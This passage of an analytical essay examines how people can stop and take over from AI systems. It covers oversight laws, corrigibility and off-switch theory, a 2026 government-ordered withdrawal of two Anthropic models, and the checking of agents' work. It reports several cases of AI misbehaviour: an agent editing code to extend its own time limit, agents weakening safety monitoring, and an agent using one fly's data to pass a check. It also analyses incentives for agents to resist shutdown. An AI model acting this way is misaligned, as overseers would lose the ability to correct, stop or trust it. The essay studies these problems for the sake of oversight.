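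Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected partly because it singled out large and expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. Article 14 does roughly what Newsom wanted. It covers a small learned controller in charge of a refinery unit, which the Californian bill would have left out, but not a powerful general-purpose model with no listed use, which the bill would have covered. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it has no shutdown duty.

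Montana came closer to requiring a real fallback but dropped the requirement before enacting its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which mainly restricts the government's power to limit private use of computers. An earlier version of the bill would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to have a tested plan for operating without it. The enacted law requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as NIST's, and the deployer can write the policy after the AI is in service. Accounts that describe the law as a shutdown mandate fit the earlier version better.

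The abandoned text was short and left "reasonable" undefined. But unlike Article 14 and SB 1047, it both put the duty on the organization that would have to do the work and covered running the facility as well as stopping the AI.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain has no comparable statute. In November 2026 Andy Burnham called for humans always to keep control of AI and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September.

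Governments can easily agree that people must be able to "step in" without agreeing whether that means stopping a system, holding it or running it themselves. Negotiators could make the compact more useful by asking each country to name the services that must continue when an AI stops, and to report how long each service has actually run without AI. Independent checks, already on the British list, could then include watching a drill.

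### Whether a law can create a capable overseer

Even an imperfect oversight law can change what happens in a control room. It gives someone the authority to stop the machine, which matters when stopping costs money and the person at the console is junior. It also makes designers consider the overseer while the design is still cheap to change. At Superior, a duty to let people monitor the process properly might have led someone to install the missing pressure gauge. A company that breaches its duties under Article 14 or 26 can also be fined before anyone gets hurt, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

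Critics reply that such laws assume a capable overseer. Naito (2026) argues in *The Supervision Paradox* that people can check only so much in a day, while competition keeps increasing AI output and the law still holds people responsible. Past a certain point, in this view, the overseer is there mainly to take the blame. Naito adds that people who read a great deal of AI output get used to its style and notice fewer errors, even when they are paying attention. Naito proposes limiting AI output to what people can check, with daily caps on cases and a ban on approving them in batches.

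Some invented figures illustrate this argument. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to check a case properly, which allows 80 cases in an eight-hour day. The AI makes a mistake in 1% of them and the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, so about one reaches the public every twelve days. The employer then raises the load to 800 cases a day. The reviewer now has 36 seconds for each and catches perhaps 30% of the mistakes, so between five and six reach the public every day, seventy times as many as before, even though the employer still has a human overseer.

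Naito goes too far in claiming that better models cannot make up for this. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.01%, an office handling 800 cases a day would let fewer mistakes through than one handling 80 with the old model. The claim holds if output grows without limit while the error rate never falls below some fixed level, but no real office has unlimited cases. Naito presents the argument as a chain of conditions rather than a measurement, and restricts it to high-stakes work whose correctness nobody can check mechanically.

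A cap on cases would not suit a controller that adjusts valves every few seconds, because it cannot wait for approval. The equivalent for a plant would be to limit how far the controller may move the process before operators have practised in the new conditions.

The Commission could deal with part of the problem without a new law. Article 26 already requires overseers to have the "necessary competence", and the forthcoming guidelines could explain what is necessary in each setting. Where people can switch the AI off and wait, knowing when and how to stop it may be enough. Where the service has to continue, the guidelines could say that competence includes being able to run the process from the state in which the AI normally leaves it, and that the deployer should keep the results of a recent test. A deployer could dispute that reading in court, but it would have to explain how it planned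 to suspend a risky system, as the law requires, without cutting off its customers.

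## The off-switch game and other proposals for AI that accepts being stopped

A law that requires a stop button cannot guarantee that a capable AI will let people use it. The controller at Yokkaichi adjusts two valves and presumably has no way to interfere with its own switch. A general-purpose agent that can write software and send messages might have several ways to interfere. Since 2015, theorists have worked on how to design an agent that would not use them.

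Proposals for AI that accepts being stopped describe such agents as having preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) uses the word as shorthand for behaviour, so that an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first. The theory does not require an AI to fear being switched off.

### Why a stop button is hard to add

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also keep itself correctable when it changes its own code or builds other agents.

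Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from carrying on. If its designers award 60 points for shutting down on command, it gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If they award 140, it gains by getting someone to press the button, and might do something harmful to make that happen. Only an award of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the award has to change whenever the agent's expected score from carrying on changes.

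A technique called utility indifference automatically adjusts the award so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that, until someone presses it, such an agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will. It therefore won't give up anything to block the button, but it also won't give up anything to make the machinery it builds obey a stop command. In the earlier example of a reactor that was safe to stop only below 155 °C, such an agent would have no reason of its own to stay below that temperature.

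The same reasoning might lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown whenever it got bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. If the agent first builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent counts only cases where the button is unpressed, so it values this plan at 10 points.

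A later result suggests that a better reward function won't solve the whole problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in *Corrigibility* across a class of tasks, some of which let the agent tamper with its own reward. The proof does not rule out other agent designs, or a reward function that works for one particular task.

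### Interruptions that don't affect learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied the narrower problem of how interruptions affect an agent that learns by trial and error. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to switch it off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in. A different robot might learn to disable the switch.

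One proposal treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of the task. A safely interruptible agent eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates how good an action is by adding the reward it brings to the value of the best action available next, so the estimate doesn't fall if a person then forces the agent to do something else. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced action can lower the estimate for the action that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

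The result requires very little of the person, who may interrupt for good or bad reasons, but the designers must already have given the agent the right reward and must supply the behaviour it follows when interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff. The proofs for these two algorithms also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. That assumption fails in a refinery, where an explosion can't be undone. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of the result to worlds with permanent mistakes, but only for an idealized agent that no computer could run.

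### Letting a person veto the action

In both of these approaches, the agent learns nothing from the fact that someone wants to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent treats that fact as useful information.

The game has one person and one robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

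Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U]. A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to that person is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the robot's best alternative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

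Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. A person who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring to that person is worth 9. The robot gains 2 points by leaving its off switch enabled, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

The gain from waiting depends on the person's choice carrying information about U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would never be better than the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off.

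### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that people are not always rational. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch.

To put numbers on this, suppose the person judges correctly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead with probability 0.9p and earns 10. The bad one slips through with probability 0.1(1 − p) and costs 20. Deferring is then worth

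9p − 2(1 − p) = 11p − 2

Deferring is worth at least 7, the value of ignoring the switch, only if the probability p that the person is right is at least 9/11, or about 0.82. If the person is right 80% of the time, deferring is worth 6.8, so the robot does slightly better by its own estimate if it ignores the switch.

So far, stopping has been free. Suppose it costs 5, perhaps because the plant loses a batch. The person stops the robot correctly with probability 0.1p and wrongly with probability 0.9(1 − p), so the expected cost is 5 × (0.9 − 0.8p), or 4.5 − 4p. Deferring is now worth

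11p − 2 − (4.5 − 4p) = 15p − 6.5

and p must reach 0.90. If a stop cost more than 20, it would be worse than the bad action, and the robot would have no reason to defer to anyone. A refinery shutdown that can cause an explosion might fall into this category.

The required accuracy also rises with the robot's own reliability. These figures keep the same gains and losses but change the probability that the action is good:

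| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Accuracy needed if stopping is free | Accuracy needed if stopping costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.00 | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

As the machine improves, people have to improve too, or it no longer has a reason to defer to them, at least by its own estimate. They are unlikely to keep up. As Bainbridge pointed out, owners often automate a task because people were not good enough at it. If stopping loses 5, the person happens to need exactly the same accuracy as the machine.

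Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the same kind of curve as the one in the chess model for finding the best move. This hardly changes the result in the first example, where the person still has to be right about 81% of the time overall.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of being misled by a user's answer can give an AI reason to act without asking. In one example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is always reliable. If the answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by booking without asking.

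A robot could also ask the person and then decide for itself, but this is a much weaker safeguard than obeying. In the earlier example with a person who is right 80% of the time, a veto lowers the chance that the action is good from 90% to 69%. Going ahead is still worth about 0.8 points on average, so the robot would override the veto.

### An AI that overrates itself

Every figure in the table is the machine's own estimate, and an off switch exists because the machine might be mistaken. So even if the table shows that a person is wrong more often than the machine, that may not justify letting the machine overrule them.

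Suppose the robot believes its action is good with probability 99% when the true figure is 90%, and the person is right 95% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. In fact acting is worth 7 and deferring 8.45, so the person could have helped, but the robot was too confident to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

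They also warn that an agent with too little confidence is ineffective. Designers therefore can't make the robot safe just by telling it to doubt everything. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. Neth objects that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human wishes correctly, but once people can mislead the robot, its behaviour depends on its initial beliefs about those wishes, which are probably just as hard to specify.

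This is a good reason to want an AI that obeys a stop command without first calculating whether obeying is worthwhile. But if the machine really is right 99% of the time and the person only 80%, always deferring is worth about 7.9, compared with 9.7 for acting. A company might reasonably refuse to accept that loss on every routine valve adjustment. It could instead let the AI make routine adjustments without asking but require it to obey whenever someone steps in. People rarely step in, so the loss would be much smaller.

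Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried about AI resisting in the cases that matter most. He argues that a person who urgently asks an AI to stop gives it evidence that something terrible may happen, and that an AI that cares at all about people should take that seriously. The arithmetic partly supports him. When the machine is right 99.9% of the time and the bad outcome is a loss of 20, the person must be right 99.8% of the time for deferring to be the better choice. If the loss is 2,000, the person needs to be right only about 83% of the time.

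But this works only if the AI recognizes how bad the outcome could be, because one that has overlooked the danger will still use the figure of 20. Thorstad replies that an AI that sometimes misjudges people's wishes is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair criticism of arguments that treat resistance as nearly inevitable. It is less reassuring to someone designing a fallback, who has to plan for an AI that has gone wrong, including one that misunderstands the warning.

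### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Thornley tries to make obedience independent of both the AI's goals and its estimate of people. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when this means giving up something they value. One condition is that the agent can rank all outcomes on a single scale. A short run and a long run can then tie, but any small improvement to the long run breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

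He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would reliably choose a long run that earns 9 points over a long run that earns 6. It would choose at random between a short run that earns 3 and either of the long ones. Improving the long run from 6 to 9 makes no difference to that choice, because the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths.

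Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, an agent like this won't give up anything it values to change when it is shut down. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. He calls this a third line of defence, in case training fails to give an AI either the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. The approach should work even for an agent that wants only to make paperclips, because such an agent would compare numbers of paperclips only between runs of the same length.

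The training method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a run length. Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, have since used it on four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and updated their results in October 2026.

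In one of their test questions, a model has to summarize a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when the summary would score 3 out of 10, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when it would score 9. The model can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but doing so lowers both scores by 2 points. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximizer would write it. A neutral agent would not, because the script makes the summary worse whether the shutdown comes early or late.

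Compared with ordinary training, the new method reduced the share of answers in which models gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When the benefit of influencing shutdown was small, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The researchers repeated the experiments with the answer options in random order after finding that the order had partly caused some of their earlier results. The effect is real but partial, and the models were answering written questions about imaginary shutdowns. The next section covers how AI agents behave when they have real tools.

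Neutrality may also make agents less useful. Thorstad gives the example of a grid where an agent can press a button for extra time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. Cullen and colleagues report that their neutral grid agents were 11–17% more useful than ordinary ones in new settings, but they measured usefulness relative to the length of run the agent chose, which leaves out this loss. The loss would matter little for a plant controller, since the owner decides how long it runs, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that ought to ask for another week to finish a project.

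Another objection is that neutrality may not be enough. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a neutral agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, so it might plan for carrying on afterwards.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose the opposite of neutrality, an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off and harm nobody. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down, which Goldstein and Robinson consider a less serious problem. If the AI ran something important, its shutdown would also force staff to take over without warning.

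### What people inherit after the stop

For a more capable AI, willingness to be stopped has to be a sixth condition for a successful human takeover. The first five left it out because an ordinary plant controller can't refuse. If those five together hold 59% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, a takeover from an AI that always obeys still succeeds 59% of the time.

The theories barely cover the other five. In the off-switch game, being switched off is worth 0 and the game ends. Setting that value to 0 is mathematically harmless, because only differences between outcomes matter, but it hides what happens after the AI is switched off.

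Soares and colleagues assume in their model that an AI's designers can already describe a safe shutdown, but they call this assumption "unrealistic" in a footnote. They ask what an AI should do if someone stops it while it is constructing a building. Abandoning the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the half-finished building would require parts of the AI to keep working for hours or days. Designers of emergency stops for machines face a similar choice.

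*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn any goal into one that accepts correction. It also cites Carey and Everitt's list of requirements, under which an AI must keep people informed enough to know when to stop it and must ensure that stopping does no harm. The transformation makes the AI obey a command to stop, but it meets these two requirements only if the original goal includes them. If the designers forgot to include them, the AI will stop when asked but may leave a dangerous process behind.

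Some ways of making an AI willing to stop could make it harder for a human to take over from it. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare for an interruption. The chess engine Expector, by contrast, was a good partner because it prepared for handovers. A designer who wants an AI that both accepts interruption and prepares for it would have to include the needs of whoever takes over in the AI's goal.

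Orseau and Armstrong raised a similar problem at the end of their paper when they suggested studying scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's stop at two o'clock every night. The agent should arrange its current tasks so that the stop does as little harm as possible. They thought this might need a completely different solution. Such an agent could prepare for planned maintenance but would have no time to prepare for an emergency stop.

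## Withdrawing a general-purpose AI, and how it differs from a plant

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw two AI models that people were already using. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems. That Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either model, and the company switched both off for everyone.

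The models still worked, so nobody had to notice a fault or decide whether to stop. Users only had to find another way to continue their work.

### Switched off on a Friday evening

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). New Statesman (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to respond. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Customers got essentially no notice, at an hour when few American companies have staff ready to change their software.

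They also had little reason to expect the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) states that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had long advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments therefore had no formal chance to say which services might depend on the models.

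The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter that also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

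### What users lost and what they switched to

People who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps could continue at once with a weaker model. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a guide to the change, open sessions ended with an error, and new ones ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Companies whose software sent requests to Fable 5 got errors until a developer switched the software to another model.

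Few users have described any harm. A writer at the computer hardware site ServeTheHome had one development project "stopped in its tracks" because older Claude models were much less accurate at it. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, made the most serious claim when it sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the filing, in which Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said the order was sidelining its engineers. These allegations are hard to accept in full. Legion had used Fable 5 for three days at most, and its Canadian developers could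 still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Legion also feared falling behind its competitors, but the order took Fable 5 away from them too.

Traffic figures suggest that many people continued with older models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examines OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% two weeks later. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7% and, according to the article, took most of the share Anthropic lost. But Z.ai had released a new, much cheaper model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, and might have gained those users anyway. Anthropic's traffic in the last full week of June was still about 23% higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so they probably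 had less trouble than companies that had built their software around one model.

Nobody appears to have published a count of failed jobs, lost hours or accidents. The New Statesman judged the disruption minimal because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. Later commentary has mostly been about the government's power over AI releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the government has not published its framework for advanced models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. Customers therefore can't use it to judge which model they might lose next.

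Three days is too short for people to lose a skill or for an organization to reorganize its work around a model. The June withdrawal showed that people can give up a new tool quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about giving up one they have relied on for three years.

### An older model takes over

If someone switched off the AI at Yokkaichi, a person would have to adjust the valves. In June, however, much of the work passed from one machine to another, as it does when Google's cooling system goes back to fixed rules. This is the best reason to think the comparison with plants is too pessimistic. A developer's previous model needs no training course, can serve many customers at once, and does not lose its skills while a newer model does the job.

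Anthropic was already using this fallback before the order. Its launch post said that Opus 4.8 would answer requests on some sensitive topics in place of Fable 5, so handovers were routine. But a single request is much easier to hand over than a long job Fable 5 has half finished. The post also said that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, which fits the trouble at ServeTheHome.

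Figures from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, give a rough idea of the loss. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend is smooth, a fallback model that is m months older than the best one has a time horizon of

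27 / 2^(m/3.6) hours

| Age of the fallback model compared with the best | Task it completes half the time |
|---|---|
| Same age | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months older | 13.5 hours |
| 7.2 months older | 6.8 hours |
| 12 months older | 2.7 hours |

These estimates come from a trend, not from tests of particular models. They suggest that an office whose agents do half-hour jobs would hardly notice having to use last year's model. An office that gives its agents three-day projects would have to split each one into ten or more pieces and combine the results. Someone would need to know how to do that, so some of the work would return to people.

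The older model is a weaker reserve when people withdraw an AI because they no longer trust it. Two models from one company may share training data and methods, and therefore flaws. A competitor's model is less likely to have the same flaw, but in June the government limited that choice too. At its request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group on 26 June. Approval for a broad launch came in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A customer who wanted to replace one new American model with another would have had to wait for both.

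Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own computers, so no government can take it away from all its users in one evening. That makes it a dependable reserve for a company that fears losing its supplier, but nobody could recall it if it turned out to be dangerous.

### Undoing the work, or letting it wait

Programmers can also often undo what an AI has done by restoring an earlier version of their code (a rollback), whereas chemical engineers can't turn overheated product back into feedstock. In many software jobs, people who take over from an agent can therefore start from a state they know, which meets the fifth condition for a successful takeover.

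Rollback works best when people find the mistake early. Suppose an agent makes 40 changes a day to a program, and after ten working days somebody discovers that one of the first day's changes was wrong. Restoring the version from before that change would discard as many as 399 good ones. Removing only the bad change takes more skill, because later changes may depend on it. If staff checked the program properly every evening, they would never have to discard more than about 40 changes. At Knight Capital, returning to older code made the fault worse because other parts of the system had since changed.

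Rollback also can't retrieve an email or a payment that has left the organization. A company can reduce this problem by delaying such actions after an agent prepares them. With a one-hour delay on payments, stopping the agent would also cancel any payments it had prepared in the past hour. The delay slows work, but this matters little for most invoices.

Much of what general-purpose AI does can wait. Legion's developers could postpone a new feature, but operators have to keep controlling a distillation column for as long as it runs. The exemption of 26 June suggests that the government thought defending critical infrastructure was more urgent than other work. Even so, most of those defenders had already gone two weeks without Mythos 5 by then.

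### Results that people can keep

People need no fallback for a mathematical proof once an AI has written it in a formal language such as Lean. A fairly simple program can check that every step follows from the ones before, even if no person could have found the proof. AI systems produced several important proofs in this form in 2026. If a government withdrew those systems, people could go on using the theorems.

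Machine-checked proof is an exception to Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor can't check a machine that decides better than people do. The supervisor has to trust the checking program and check that the formal statement means what people think it means. For a famous problem, many experts can check the statement even if none of them could have proved it. They may still be unable to extend the result, since a proof can be correct at every step yet give a reader little idea of why the theorem is true.

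Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program always meets a written specification. They could also prove that a controller keeps a reactor below 175 °C in a mathematical model, but the proof would apply to the real reactor only while that reactor behaved like the model. At Torrance, a valve had worn away over six years, so a proof that assumed an unworn valve would not have ruled out the leak.

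### The right number by the wrong method

Most of what agents produce has no formal checker, so people have to judge it in other ways. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a team in a computational biology laboratory that gives AI agents ordinary research tasks and then examines the results and the records of each run.

In one task, the agent had to use recordings of fruit flies exposed to a small light to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. It was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the group. The agent passed because its figures fell within the permitted margin. When the researchers read through its steps, they found that it had used data from only one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed.

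Suppose three flies move at 8, 12 and 16 millimetres a second. An agent that reports the second fly's speed as the average gets the right answer, 12. If the speeds in the next batch are 8, 12 and 25, the average is 15, and the same shortcut gives a figure that is a fifth too low. Staff who trusted the agent after the first batch would also trust the second figure, because it looks just as reasonable.

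An error in frame numbering is even harder to see. The team used the speed of a fly's leg to decide whether the leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checked the result with a simple plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines should rise and fall in turn. However, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label ends up one frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

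The fieldwork does not show how often agents make such mistakes, because it comes from a benchmarking team and Passi and Singh chose the cases to illustrate problems. The team reviewed the agents' work afterwards instead of watching them continuously, and it already knew what the answer to the fly-speed task should be. A laboratory using an agent to learn something new would have no known answer to compare with the agent's, and would probably find fewer of the errors.

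Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking the AI to explain its steps is quicker, but its account may be incomplete or wrong.

Passi and Singh argue that a pause button doesn't help unless users can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. This is true when a person has to take over the work. Someone who continues the fly analysis has to know that the agent skipped a step, or the mistake will affect everything that follows. But a simple stop can help without this knowledge, as CME's software did in 2010, when it helped the market without identifying the cause of the crash.

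The biologists also disagreed about how much of the method to put in their instructions to the agent. Short instructions gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while long ones described the steps. The team worried that long instructions made its tests too easy. But long instructions are useful to an organization that may have to do without its AI, because a person could follow them too. If the agent works out the method itself every time, the organization may have thousands of results but no description of how to produce more.

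Passi and Singh recommend that organizations insist on access to an agent's records before adopting it. Staff would need those records most on the day they lost the agent, which is a bad time to start asking the supplier for them.

### No fixed limits to trip

General-purpose AI mostly lacks anything like a plant's separate safety system. In 2024 Sakana AI tested an agent meant to automate scientific research, and limited how long each experiment could run. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit was in software that the agent could change. A reactor's controller cannot change the 175 °C limit this way if engineers have kept the safety system separate.

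Anthropic surrounds its models with separate, smaller AI systems, called classifiers, which examine each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Like a plant's safety system, they act without waiting for a person, but they have to judge what a request means, which no instrument can measure. Anthropic therefore sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. The new classifier in July blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Plant engineers also accept unnecessary shutdowns, but they can say in advance which temperature will cause one.

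Companies can build something closer to a true trip when an AI's actions pass through a system it does not control. A bank can refuse any payment above $1,000 from an agent's account, and a database can let the agent read records but not delete them. These limits work even if the agent's reasoning is badly wrong. They don't stop it from giving bad advice or writing subtly wrong code.

The operating envelope of a general-purpose AI, the range of requests it handles safely, is also largely unknown. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, two governments and several outside organizations spent thousands of hours looking for ways around its safeguards. The order came three days after the launch. Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to bypasses. The simplified Tennessee Eastman plant had about half a million combinations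 of settings, while a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word requests. Nearly all of those requests are nonsense, but testers still can't map the safe ones among the rest as engineers map a reactor's safe settings.

A plant also does not act against the people who run it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The off-switch game concerns whether an AI lets people stop it, but an agent that weakens monitoring can prevent the fallback earlier, because nobody learns that there is anything to stop. Refinery gauges can also fail, but a more capable AI agent may be better at hiding a problem, while improving the rest of a plant does not make a faulty gauge harder to detect.

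Finally, a distillation column is in one place, whereas Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's account, and all of its users lost it at once. If there had been no older model, they would all have been looking for spare people at the same moment, like the operators of the stalled robotaxis. Copies of a model can also do the same damage in many places at once, and each customer may see only a small part of it. If a thousand laboratories used the same agent and it put their labels off by one frame, the error could spread through a whole field before anyone compared results.

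### Who could take the work back

People could probably still take back most of the work that AI does now, though they would do it more slowly. Skilled people can do METR's tasks, since METR measures the tasks' length in human working time. The difficulty is the amount of work. Suppose five engineers supervise agents that complete 20 tasks a week, each of which would take a skilled person 27 hours. That is 540 hours of work, and five people working 40 hours each have 200. Without the agents, the engineers could finish about seven of the 20 tasks, even if they were as quick as METR's experts and had nothing else to do.

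They would also need to know what the agents had been doing. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is encouraging, but the changes made without a person accumulate. If a file goes through ten changes and each has an independent 12% chance of involving nobody, there is a 72% chance that at least one involved nobody (1 − 0.88¹⁰). "Steer" could also mean anything from designing a change to approving it, so 88% is an upper limit on how much of the code somebody understands.

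The quality of some work might improve if people took it back. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group broke the laboratory's normal rule, which Passi and Singh give as "compute per fly, then average". The scientists recognized the shortcut when they read through the agent's steps, so they evidently still know how to do the analysis. Losing the agent would probably slow their work more than it would lower its quality. An AI might also overrate its own work, so it should not decide whether people are ready to replace it.

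This reserve of skill depends on people who learned the work before AI did it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes Nat McAleese of Anthropic, who had "barely written a line of code since fable", and Liv Gorton, who had joined about a month earlier and had written almost no code. Two remarks by staff at the company that makes the model are weak evidence about programmers elsewhere. McAleese had also found an earlier Claude model barely able to code, so the change was recent and McAleese can probably still program without AI. A recruit who starts a first job this way may never learn to. Deskilling at a plant takes a generation of operators, but within a few years programming could be divided between people who have written code and people who have only supervised AI writing it.

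For some tasks, no earlier generation of workers ever did the work by hand. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A bank could use it to search every program it owns, which its staff never did because the bank could not have hired enough of those experts. If the bank lost the model, it would go back to searching a few programs and leaving the rest unsearched.

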